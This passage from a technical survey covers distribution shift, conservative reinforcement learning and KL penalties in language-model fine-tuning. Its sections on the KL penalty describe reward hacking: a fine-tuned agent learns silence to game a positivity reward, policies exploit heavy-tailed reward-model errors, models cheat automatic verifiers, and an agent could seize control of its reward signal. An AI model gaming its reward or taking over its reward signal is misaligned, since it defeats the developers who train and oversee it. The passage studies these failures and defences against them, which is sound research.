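The first condition guarantees that the current step is familiar when $G$ is low, and the second guarantees that the agent always has a next action that does not raise $G$. An agent that starts with $G\le-\log c$ can therefore keep the density at $c$ or above forever. The least restrictive choice of $G$ is the highest value of $-\log P$ that the agent reaches even if it acts as cautiously as possible from then on. In the example, $G$ is at least 6.9 for the left turn and 2.3 for the right. The limit is $-\log 0.05=3.0$, so the agent has to turn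 right.

The guarantee assumes deterministic dynamics and an exact $G$. Kang and colleagues also bound the effect of errors in a learned $G$, but the bound requires the density model to be nearly right for every state and action. This is a strong requirement because density models can assign high likelihood to unfamiliar inputs.

The policy that collected the data determines how much freedom the constraint leaves the agent. Kang and colleagues illustrate this with a system that spirals outwards when uncontrolled. If the data come from random actions, the agent can stay at high density only in a tiny region near the centre, but if they come from a controller that stabilises the system, it can stay within most of the high-density region.

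In simulations of a hopping robot, a lunar lander and insulin dosing, the method outperformed constraints based on density alone or on disagreement between several models, when each used its best threshold. The hopper fell over when the threshold was too loose and stood still when it was too strict.

### The KL penalty in language models

Developers commonly fine-tune a language model by reinforcement learning from human feedback. They start from a base model $\pi_0$, which has learned to predict or imitate human text. People compare its answers, and a reward model learns to predict their preferences. The developers then train a policy $\pi$ to maximise

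$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-b\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

where $r(y)$ is the predicted reward for answer $y$ and $b$ sets the strength of the penalty. The reward model learned from answers like the base model's, so it is more reliable on those than on very different ones.

The policy that maximises this objective is $\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/b}$. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the base model as a prior and the reward as evidence that updates it. An answer that is impossible under the base model stays impossible. But if two equally good answers have the same probability under the base model, and the reward model overrates one of them by 2 points, then with $b=0.5$ the overrated answer becomes $e^4\approx55$ times as likely as the other.

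The penalty for making a rare action common is often small. Suppose the base model takes an action with probability $q$, while the new policy takes it with probability $a$ and otherwise behaves as before. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}=a\log\frac aq+(1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-q}$$

| How often the new policy takes the action | KL in nats if $q$ is one in a million | KL in nats if $q$ is one in a trillion |
|---|---|---|
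| 1% of the time | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| 10% | 1.06 | 2.44 |
| 50% | 6.2 | 13.1 |
| Always | 13.8 | 27.6 |

Making a one-in-a-million action 10,000 times as common costs only 0.08 nats. With $b=0.1$, even taking it every time costs 1.4 points of reward.

### Why an imitator leaves room for new behaviour

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, point out that the base model only approximates the people whose behaviour developers trust. If those people never take a particular action, but the base model takes it once in 1,000 times, the divergence of the people from the base model is only 0.001 nats, so the imitation looks excellent. A policy identical to the base model incurs no penalty, yet its divergence from the people is infinite.

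Their main argument concerns a Bayesian imitator, which averages over many hypotheses about how a person behaves. For example, a teacher may never have had a student write entirely in capitals. One hypothesis is that the teacher would carry on as usual if that happened, and another is that the teacher would never speak again. Both fit every recorded conversation equally well, so the data cannot change their relative weights.

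Suppose the imitator halves a hypothesis's prior weight for every extra bit needed to describe it. If the second hypothesis takes 20 more bits than the first, it has about a millionth of the first one's weight. More generally, every hypothesis about the teacher has a variant in which the teacher falls permanently silent after the first message in capitals. If each variant takes 20 extra bits, the variants together hold at least about a millionth of the total weight. An agent can therefore wait for such a message and then stay silent, which adds at most 20 bits (13.9 nats) to its KL divergence from the imitator, however long the conversation lasts.

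Cohen and colleagues generalise this from silence to the pursuit of reward. For any event $E$ that has not happened before, they prove that once it happens, some policy gets as close as desired to the maximum expected reward, with a KL divergence from the imitator of at most roughly

$$K(U)+K(E)+K(v\xi)+d\ \text{ bits}$$

Here $K$ is the length of the shortest program that describes a given object, $U$ is the reward rule, $v$ is the reward the policy must exceed, $\xi$ is the probability the imitator assigns to the history so far, and $d$ is a small constant. The bound does not depend on how safely the demonstrators behaved. More demonstrations help only by making simple events less likely to be new. The complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

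The theorem assumes an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis, which no real computer can run. It proves that such policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. The result is worrying only if obtaining near-maximal reward is harmful, for example because the agent can best do so by seizing control of its reward signal.

Cohen and colleagues tested whether something similar happens in practice by fine-tuning an agent based on Mixtral, a language model from 2023. The agent played a teacher, and its reward increased with an automatic rating of how positive a student's replies were. They used the unmodified Mixtral as both the student and the base model, and fixed the total KL divergence allowed over each 256-token conversation.

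With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply scored a neutral 0.5 out of 1. Most of the KL divergence came at the start, because once the conversation had fallen silent, the base model also assigned a high probability to silence. With a budget of 10 nats, the agent stayed silent only part of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo rated the base model's conversations above the 10-nat agent's in 85 percent of comparisons, and above the 20-nat agent's in 89 percent.

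Silence was no rarer in longer conversations with the same total KL budget, although the average KL per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to track the total KL divergence. Their experiment shows that an agent can switch a real language model to simple, unhelpful behaviour with little divergence. It does not test whether policies with near-maximal reward are generally simple, and it used only six successful training runs.

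### Heavy-tailed reward errors

The penalty can also fail when the base model is perfectly trustworthy. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) split the reward into true usefulness and an error. They consider the case where the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error larger than $t$ shrinks more slowly than $e^{-kt}$ for every positive $k$.

Suppose the base model gets a reward above $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$, and a new policy raises that probability to $10/t$. This adds at least about 10 to the average reward. The new policy's KL divergence from the base model is 0.15 nats at $t=1{,}000$ and 0.0003 nats at $t=1{,}000{,}000$. If the base model's probability were $e^{-t}$ instead, the divergence would stay near 10 nats. When rewards are heavy-tailed, a policy can therefore have a very large average reward and almost no KL penalty. If the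 extreme rewards come from errors in the reward, the policy's answers are on average no more useful than the base model's.

Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. A search for token sequences that one of the models scored too highly found one that scored 1.9 points above average. A policy that produced this sequence 1 percent of the time would gain only 0.02 points of average reward, but its KL divergence from the base model would rise by 13.35 nats because the sequence is so improbable under that model. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences.

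Kwa and colleagues also prove that usefulness can grow without limit as the penalty weakens if usefulness has no upper bound, usefulness and the error both have light tails, and the two are independent. Usefulness and the error are probably not independent in practice, and Kwa and colleagues think this explains why Gao and colleagues (2023) saw true performance fall when they optimised a reward model too far.

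Limiting the reward to a fixed range prevents the heavy-tailed failure, although it would distort a task such as share trading, where rare large gains and losses matter. The limit does not remove the problem Cohen and colleagues describe, because their theorem already assumes rewards between 0 and 1.

### Stronger penalties

One response is to use the chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2=\sum_y\pi(y)^2/\pi_0(y)-1$, which penalises large increases in probability more heavily than the KL divergence does. If a policy takes an action 1 percent of the time that has a one-in-a-million probability under $\pi_0$, the chi-squared divergence is about 100, while the KL divergence is about 0.08.

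Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a guarantee for this penalty. Suppose the reward used in training has a correlation $r>0$ with the true reward on the states and actions that the base policy visits. If a new policy raises the training reward by $\tilde\Delta$ standard deviations, it raises the true reward by at least

$$\frac1r\Big(\tilde\Delta-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

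standard deviations, where $\chi^2$ compares how often the two policies visit each state and action. With $r=0.9$ and $\chi^2=100$, the training reward has to rise by more than 4.4 standard deviations before the bound guarantees any improvement.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties in four realistic tasks. The table gives each method's median true reward over five runs at its best penalty strength. Higher is better, and the traffic and insulin rewards are in thousands.

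| Method | Traffic | Pandemic policy | Insulin | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | −57.4 | −29.6 | −599 | 9.2 |
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| KL on states and actions visited | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as above |
| Chi-squared on states and actions visited | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |

Any of these penalties was far better than none. For insulin, whether the penalty compared actions or visited states mattered much more than whether it used KL or chi-squared. Giving slightly less insulin at every step barely changes the actions but eventually leaves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. For the language model, the difference between KL and chi-squared was within the variation between runs. A larger reward model was used in place of the true reward in that experiment. Developers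 also cannot normally use the true reward to choose the penalty strength.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) uses a chi-squared penalty for learning directly from recorded preferences, with a guarantee against over-optimisation. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use the Rényi divergence:

$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\frac1{\alpha-1}\log\sum_y\pi(y)^\alpha\,\pi_0(y)^{1-\alpha}$$

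This divergence approaches the KL divergence as $\alpha$ approaches 1 and punishes large increases in probability more as $\alpha$ grows. Limiting it provably also limits the average reward for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, whereas a limit on KL allows that average to grow without bound. The proof covers only the reward used in training and does not bound the harm a policy can do within the limit.

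In the experiments, a reward model's scores were made heavy-tailed by raising them to powers of up to 10. The score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed with a KL penalty, but generally rose and levelled off with Rényi penalties. Part of this benefit may come from a stricter penalty overall, because the penalty weight was the same throughout and the Rényi divergence for $\alpha>1$ is never smaller than the KL divergence.

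A Rényi penalty is larger than a KL penalty for occasional extreme actions, but not for a complete switch to new behaviour. If a policy always takes an action that the base model takes once in a million times, its Rényi divergence is 13.8 nats for every $\alpha$, the same as its KL divergence. So if a KL limit allows that switch, a Rényi limit of the same size does too.

Total variation distance, another common measure, is a poor substitute for KL divergence. Giving a 1 percent probability to an action that the base model never takes adds only 0.01 to the total variation distance, but it makes the policy's KL divergence from the base model infinite.

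### What the penalty costs

The KL penalty limits how far a policy moves, but not in which direction. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which studies training with automatic checkers, notes that the penalty keeps cheating rare only if the base model seldom cheats and the new policy's divergence from it is small. For example, if the base model cheats in 0.1 percent of its answers and the divergence is at most 0.01 nats, the new policy can cheat in at most about 0.8 percent of its answers.

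The penalty can also stop a model from improving on its base. In an experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training without a strong penalty made cheating less common. Raising the penalty weight to 0.3 removed that benefit and cut accuracy from 97.8 to 82.1 percent. *iADD* (2026) reports that a KL penalty made an image generator exploit its reward less, but that its own method performed better without the penalty. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that near-optimal results require either a good base policy or a good training reward, and that weakening the penalty lets the policy exploit errors in the reward.

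Some newer methods are designed to avoid this trade-off. *GARDO* (2025) makes the penalty selective and adaptive, because a policy needs no correction where the training reward ranks outputs correctly. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) instead steers training towards policies for which the reward model remains accurate.

### Imitators that ask for help

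Cohen and colleagues would keep the KL penalty but change the imitator. Their pessimistic imitator assigns each action the lowest probability it has under any sufficiently plausible hypothesis. With the remaining probability, it asks a person for help.

Suppose three plausible hypotheses about a doctor give these probabilities for the next dose:

| Dose | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B | Hypothesis C | Pessimistic imitator |
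|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 4 units | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 10 units | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | 0.40 |

An ordinary Bayesian average would give 10 units some probability, which an agent could then amplify, but the pessimistic imitator rules 10 units out. If the true description of the doctor is among the plausible hypotheses, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the doctor does. Any policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is then also within that budget of the doctor.

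The drawback is how often the agent might ask. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, proves that the cubed probability of asking, summed over all future steps, has a finite expected value. Requests must therefore become rare eventually, but the bound is very loose. With ten possible actions, a prior weight of 0.001 on the true hypothesis and a 95 percent guarantee that this hypothesis stays among the plausible ones, the bound allows the agent to ask at every step for about $2\times10^{18}$ steps.

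Imitation also limits how far an agent can surpass its mentor. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes a pessimistic agent that pursues reward directly, reaches at least its mentor's level and asks for help less and less. The paper gives only informal arguments that such an agent would do significantly better than its mentor.

Cohen and colleagues could not test their pessimistic imitator because computing it exactly is infeasible. They suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate it, but are reluctant to endorse this where mistakes could be catastrophic without a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the important hypotheses.

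## Failures on census data, patient records and text

Importance weighting works only if $p(y\mid x)$ stays fixed, and researchers cannot confirm that it does from unlabeled inputs. They can check afterwards if they have labels from both populations. When they did so on census and traffic records, they found that most of the large accuracy losses came from changes in $p(y\mid x)$.

### Dividing up a loss of accuracy

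Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, split the rise in a model's loss into parts that come from changed inputs and a part that comes from conditional shift. Let $R_0(x)$ be the model's expected loss at input $x$ in the training population and $R_*(x)$ its expected loss there at deployment. The two can be compared only at inputs that occur in both populations, so Cai and colleagues define a shared distribution that is high only where both densities are:

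$$s(x)\propto\frac{p_0(x)\,p^*(x)}{p_0(x)+p^*(x)}$$

The total change in loss is then a sum of three terms:

$$R_{p^*}(f)-R_{p_0}(f)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_s[R_0]-\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[R_0]}_{\text{familiar but harder inputs}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_s[R_*-R_0]}_{\text{conditional shift}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[R_*]-\mathbb{E}_s[R_*]}_{\text{inputs rare in training}}$$

At the skin clinic, suspicious-looking spots fall from 90 to 10 percent of images. The classifier errs on 5 percent of suspicious-looking spots and 20 percent of ordinary-looking ones. Suppose the laboratory also changes its criteria, which raises these error rates to 10 and 30 percent. The overall error rate then rises from 6.5 to 28 percent. The shared distribution is half suspicious-looking and half ordinary-looking spots, so its error rate is 12.5 percent under the old criteria and 20 percent under the new ones. The three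 terms are 12.5 − 6.5 = 6 points, 20 − 12.5 = 7.5 points and 28 − 20 = 8 points. The second term measures conditional shift, which accounts for about a third of the rise.

That share depends on the choice of $s$. Averaging the same change in error rates over the training images would give 5.5 points, and averaging it over the clinic's images would give 9.5. Cai and colleagues tried other shared distributions and found that their qualitative conclusions changed little.

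The method estimates the terms with the same classifier $g(x)$ that developers train to estimate importance weights. With samples of equal size, each training example gets a weight proportional to $g(x)$ and each deployment example a weight proportional to $1-g(x)$. Neither weight can exceed 1 before rescaling, so a few examples are much less likely to dominate the estimate than with ordinary importance weights. The method needs labels from deployment, but only enough to evaluate a model, not to train one.

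Each term points to a different remedy, which the group tested by creating shifts in census records and training models to predict whether a person has a job. When they oversampled people aged 25 or under in the training data, the model was 69 percent accurate on the general population, and reweighting raised that to 80 percent. When the training data included nobody over 25, the third term accounted for most of the loss, and the remedy was new data from older people. In a third test, they left out education, trained a model on data from West Virginia and applied it to Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. Accuracy was 70 percent in West Virginia and 61 percent in Maryland, with much of the loss due to conditional shift. Adding education back raised accuracy in Maryland to 70 percent.

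### Which kind of shift dominates in tables

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied the decomposition to naturally occurring shifts. Their benchmark, WhyShift, uses five datasets. Three come from US census surveys and are used to predict whether a person earns over $50,000, has recently moved house or has public health insurance. The other two are used to predict whether a traffic accident is severe and whether a taxi ride lasts at least half an hour. The training and deployment data come from different states, cities or years. They compared 22 methods, from logistic regression to algorithms designed for distribution shift, in more than 86,000 configurations. For the decomposition, they used the best-tuned version of XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting.

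In 87.2 percent of the population pairs where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, conditional shift accounted for over half of the drop. In 70.2 percent, it accounted for over 60 percent of the drop. It is unclear how many pairs these percentages are based on. The paper gives 169, but that is also the total number of natural pairs in its settings, and neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of pairs out of 169. The actual number was probably smaller (47 would fit both percentages). The paper's introduction also gives a lower figure, 80 percent, for the share of pairs in which conditional shift was the main cause.

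The table shows the seven pairs that the group examined most closely. The last column gives $R^2$, which measures how well a straight line predicts a configuration's accuracy at deployment from its accuracy on the training population. An $R^2$ of 1 means the prediction is perfect.

| Task and shift | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to conditional shift | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi rides, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
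| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The last row is a check on the method. The group created that shift artificially by changing the mix of ages within one state, and the decomposition showed no conditional shift, as expected.

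Where covariate shift dominated, models that did better on the training population also tended to do better at deployment. Elsewhere, performance on the training population predicted deployment performance poorly, and for accidents in Oregon it predicted almost nothing. Developers rely on this relationship when they pick a model by its score on held-out data from the training population. For several families of methods, choosing settings with a small labelled sample from the new population gave substantially better results than choosing them with held-out data.

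The researchers chose the seven pairs to cover a range of conditional shifts, so the pairs are not a random sample. Shifts did less harm in older benchmarks built from demographic groups. When the researchers trained a model on the largest group in each benchmark (white men, for example) and tested it on the smallest, it did nearly as well as a model trained on the smallest group itself. WhyShift also covers only economics and transport, so it provides no evidence about medicine.

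Wang, Liu and colleagues revised the paper in August 2025 and retitled it *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*. It now covers eight datasets, 172 pairs of populations, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations. Conditional shifts are still the most common kind. Algorithms designed to withstand shifts did no better than ordinary ones. Performance depended more on the underlying type of model and its tuning than on the set of distributions an algorithm was designed to guard against.

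### From California to Puerto Rico

In WhyShift's case study, an income model trained on 20,000 Californians was 81.4 percent accurate in California and 71.8 percent accurate in Puerto Rico. The paper gives the drop as 10.3 points, slightly more than these figures imply. Conditional shift accounts for about 9 of those points. Differences in who lives in each place, which reweighting addresses, account for only about 1 point.

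To find out where the relation had changed, the group trained one model on each population, weighted both towards the shared distribution, and fitted a small decision tree to the gap between their predictions. The gap was widest for college-educated people in fields such as management, business and education. These jobs need communication skills, and most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish. The dataset had no variable for language, so the group added one for English proficiency from the census survey. The drop in accuracy shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1.

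Leaving out English proficiency could cause a conditional shift, just as leaving out age did for lopsided spots. But the result does not prove that language explains the incomes. A model trained on Californian data learns that people with little English tend to earn less, so it will predict lower incomes in Puerto Rico. That would improve its accuracy even if wages there were lower for other reasons. Liu and colleagues describe the case study as a heuristic illustration. Adding the same variable did not significantly improve the Californian model when they applied it to South Dakota.

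The diagnosis also required labels, and used 4,000 records from Puerto Rico with known incomes. But knowing where the relation has changed can make additional labels more useful. Adding 250 records from the group the tree had picked out improved accuracy in Puerto Rico more than adding 250 chosen at random.

Other evidence also favours recording more variables. Nastl and Hardt compared predictors that used every available feature with predictors that used only features that cause the outcome, on 16 tabular tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. In theory, predictors using only the causal features should carry over better to new places. Reddy and colleagues report that the predictors with all the features performed better both on familiar data and in new domains. They attribute this to hidden causes, which a feature can help to track even if it does not affect the outcome.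 But an extra variable can also hurt, as it did in the simulated flu classifier that performed better without body temperature.

### A benchmark that points to label frequencies

In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) found a different pattern when they tested 19 methods on 15 tasks, several of them medical. Accuracy at predicting deaths in intensive care fell by 6.3 percentage points for patients with a type of insurance absent from the training data. It fell by 5.9 points for predicting readmission of diabetic patients when the source of admission changed, and by 4.5 points for diagnosing diabetes in people of a different race.

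Across tasks and methods, the size of the drop correlated at about 0.7 with the change in $p(y)$, the frequency of each label, but had no clear relation to the group's measures of covariate shift or conditional shift. Based on an exploratory analysis, the group suggests that covariate shift may explain more of the remaining drop than conditional shift does, the reverse of the WhyShift result.

However, the cause of a change in $p(y)$ cannot be inferred from the change alone. In the earlier example, the disease became more common at both hospitals, through covariate shift alone at the first and partly through conditional shift at the second. Part of the correlation may also come from using accuracy as the measure, since accuracy can change with $p(y)$ even when the model stays the same. A model that predicts survival for everyone is 90 percent accurate if 10 percent of patients die and 80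 percent accurate if 20 percent do.

In TableShift, methods designed to withstand changes in label frequencies did not close the accuracy gaps between the training and deployment populations, and often lowered accuracy on both. The models were trained without deployment data, so these methods could not estimate the new label frequencies as the confusion-matrix method and EM do. Other robust methods narrowed the gaps mainly by lowering accuracy on the training population.

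Gardner and colleagues also report that accuracy on familiar data predicts accuracy after a shift, with a correlation of 0.81. This need not contradict WhyShift, because they pooled all 15 tasks, while WhyShift compared models on one pair of populations at a time. An easy task tends to be easy in both populations, so pooling produces a correlation even if the ranking of models within each task is unreliable.

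### When people label what they see

WhyShift predicts that conditional shift will be much less common in image recognition. People label a photograph by what it shows, so the input holds nearly everything that determines the label. They would give a photograph of a cat the same label in California and Puerto Rico. By contrast, someone's age, job and education leave out most of what determines their income. The paper makes an exception for severe labelling errors and extends the argument to language.

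The argument depends on where the label comes from, not on whether the input is an image. At the skin clinic, the diagnosis comes from a biopsy, which can reveal things the photograph does not show. Identical photographs can therefore have different diagnoses, and the share of melanomas among them can differ between clinics. If a dermatologist had labelled the photographs by eye, the clinic would be much closer to the cat example.

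Conditional shift can also appear in the features a network learns from images. Cai and colleagues studied a land-use classifier trained on satellite photographs from before 2013 and tested on ones from 2016 onwards. They compared ordinary training with DANN, a method that learns features with similar distributions in both periods. DANN reduced the loss due to shifted features but greatly increased the loss due to a changed relation between features and labels. On the newer images, it was no more accurate than ordinary training.

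### Hospital models and the patients they miss

Hundreds of US hospitals adopted a model from the software company Epic that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Cai and colleagues cite a study by Wong and colleagues that found it performed "substantially worse" in use than Epic had claimed. That comparison doesn't show which kind of shift occurred. The hospitals may have had different patients, or the same measurements may have gone with a different risk of sepsis.

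Testing a model at a second hospital before release would catch some such failures, but Dockès and colleagues warn that it could miss others because separate studies can share the same bias. For example, if patients with severe symptoms are hard to recruit, every study will have too few of them. The researchers also tested a common but mistaken remedy for a shift in age, removing the effect of age from every input before training. This made predictions worse in every configuration of their UK Biobank experiment on smoking.

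A novelty detector might warn doctors about unfamiliar patients. Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) tested this in *Trust Issues* on two American databases of intensive-care records, MIMIC-III with 21,139 stays and eICU with 38,072. Their models used the first 48 hours of a stay to predict whether the patient would die in hospital, and most reached an AUROC of about 0.85. They took novelty scores from the predictors' own uncertainty, including disagreement within ensembles, and from two models of the inputs alone, a simple density model and an autoencoder.

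The first test imitated faulty data by multiplying one measurement by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000. Most of the uncertainty scores got worse as the error grew, and ended far below an AUROC of 0.5. A logistic model shows why. If a measurement adds 0.5 to a patient's log-odds of dying and everything else cancels out, the predicted risk is 62 percent. Multiplying the measurement by ten raises the predicted risk to 99.3 percent, so the model is most confident about the patient whose data are corrupt. The density model and the autoencoder did not have this problem.

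The second test was closer to hospital practice than benchmarks that swap one image dataset for another. The researchers left a group of patients out of training, such as people with epilepsy, Black patients or emergency admissions, and checked whether the detectors recognised that group as new. All the detectors recognised newborns but failed on the other groups. This time the density model and the autoencoder did not reliably help, although their worst failures were less extreme.

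Many measurements differed significantly between these groups and the remaining patients, but a significant difference between groups can be too small to tell individual patients apart. With a thousand patients in a group, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in average heart rate would be easy to detect, yet heart rate would distinguish members of the group from other patients with an AUROC of only 0.56. Ulmer and colleagues found that the missed patients seemed to be scattered among the familiar ones.

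Emergency admissions were the most worrying case, because the detectors did barely better than guessing and the AUROC for predicting death fell to between 0.71 and 0.74. In the third test, the researchers treated each database as out-of-distribution for models trained on the other. The two sets of patients hardly overlapped when plotted together, and the density model and the autoencoder were best at telling them apart. Yet the models still predicted death well on the database they weren't trained on. A hospital using these detectors could have received alarms about patients whose predictions were sound while getting no warning about those whose predictions were poor.

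The study does not establish which kind of shift affected the emergency patients. Ulmer and colleagues use "covariate shift" for any change in $p(x)$ and note that stricter definitions do not apply to their tests. The relation between measurements and death may differ for emergency patients, or the models may have extrapolated badly. Deaths among these patients may also be harder for any model to predict, even one trained on them.

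### A new style or a new meaning

Language models assign a probability to any text, which can be used directly as a density score. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He (2021) asked which changes such a score detects. They distinguish background features, which don't bear on the label, from semantic features, which do. For a classifier that decides whether a review is positive, the word "film" is background and "dreadful" is semantic.

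They fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on familiar texts and used its perplexity as the novelty score. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the average number of bits per token (a word or part of one), so predictable text scores low. They compared this score with the confidence of RoBERTa, a classifier of similar size that they had trained on the same texts. The table gives the AUROC of each score. The SNLI and MNLI datasets contain pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the first implies the second.

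| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | Perplexity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | Reviews of businesses | 0.987 | 0.575 |
| Short film reviews | Long film reviews | 0.979 | 0.662 |
| SNLI sentence pairs | MNLI pairs, from other genres | 0.967 | 0.756 |
| News on five topics | News on 36 other topics | 0.602 | 0.789 |
| Encyclopedia entries of four types | Entries of ten other types | 0.754 | 0.888 |
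| Long film reviews | The same kind, edited to reverse the verdict | 0.535 | 0.637 |
| MNLI sentence pairs | Pairs that differ by an antonym | 0.045 | 0.553 |
| MNLI sentence pairs | Pairs with a phrase repeated five times | 0.196 | 0.516 |

Perplexity was very good at detecting a new domain or style, weaker on new classes, and close to chance on reviews with the opposite meaning. A new topic is background for a sentiment classifier but a new class for a topic classifier, so a developer cannot tell which score to use without considering the task.

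A change of meaning is hard to detect because it may barely alter how surprising the words are on average. For example, reversing the verdict of a 200-word review may take only five new words. If each is 5 bits more surprising than the word it replaces, the average rises by 0.125 bits per word. If this average varies across ordinary reviews with a standard deviation of 0.5 bits, a detector that uses it has an AUROC of roughly 0.57. A new style, by contrast, makes nearly every sentence slightly less predictable, and these small effects add up.

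The last two rows show the likelihood paradox in text. Both kinds of sentence pair contain a lot of repetition, and repeated words are easy for a language model to predict. The added phrase was "and true is true". If a passage of 20 tokens takes 4 bits per token, and 20 more tokens of repetition take half a bit each, the average drops to 2.25 bits and the perplexity from 16 to under 5. The padded text then scores as more normal than anything in training. Yet a simple classifier trained on examples of these texts detected both kinds with an AUROC of 0.97 or more.

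As with the intensive-care records, an alarm was a poor guide to whether predictions had got worse. Perplexity would have flagged nearly all the business reviews for no benefit, because the classifier trained on short film reviews was 94.4 percent accurate on them, compared with 93.8 percent on the film reviews. When the same researchers moved a classifier from SNLI to RTE, a third set of sentence pairs, accuracy fell from 90.1 to 67.5 percent. Perplexity detected that shift with an AUROC of 0.946, and the warning would have been useful.

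GPT-2 and RoBERTa are tiny by 2026 standards, so these figures may not hold for current models. In the one comparison of model sizes, a larger RoBERTa detected changes of domain much better than a smaller one, but detected new classes only about as well.

### A moderation filter on ordinary comments

Classifiers that screen text for harmful content can also fail on everyday inputs that nobody wrote to deceive them. Arora and colleagues describe results on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labeled for toxicity. Other researchers had grouped the comments by whether they mention any of eight identities, such as female, Muslim or Black. A standard classifier was 34.2 percent less accurate on the group where it did worst than on average. Arora and colleagues warn that such a filter may flag a comment as toxic merely because it mentions an identity.

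As with the skin classifier, an average score can hide such a gap until the mix of inputs changes. If the worst group grew from 2 to 30 percent of comments, overall accuracy would fall by about 10 points.
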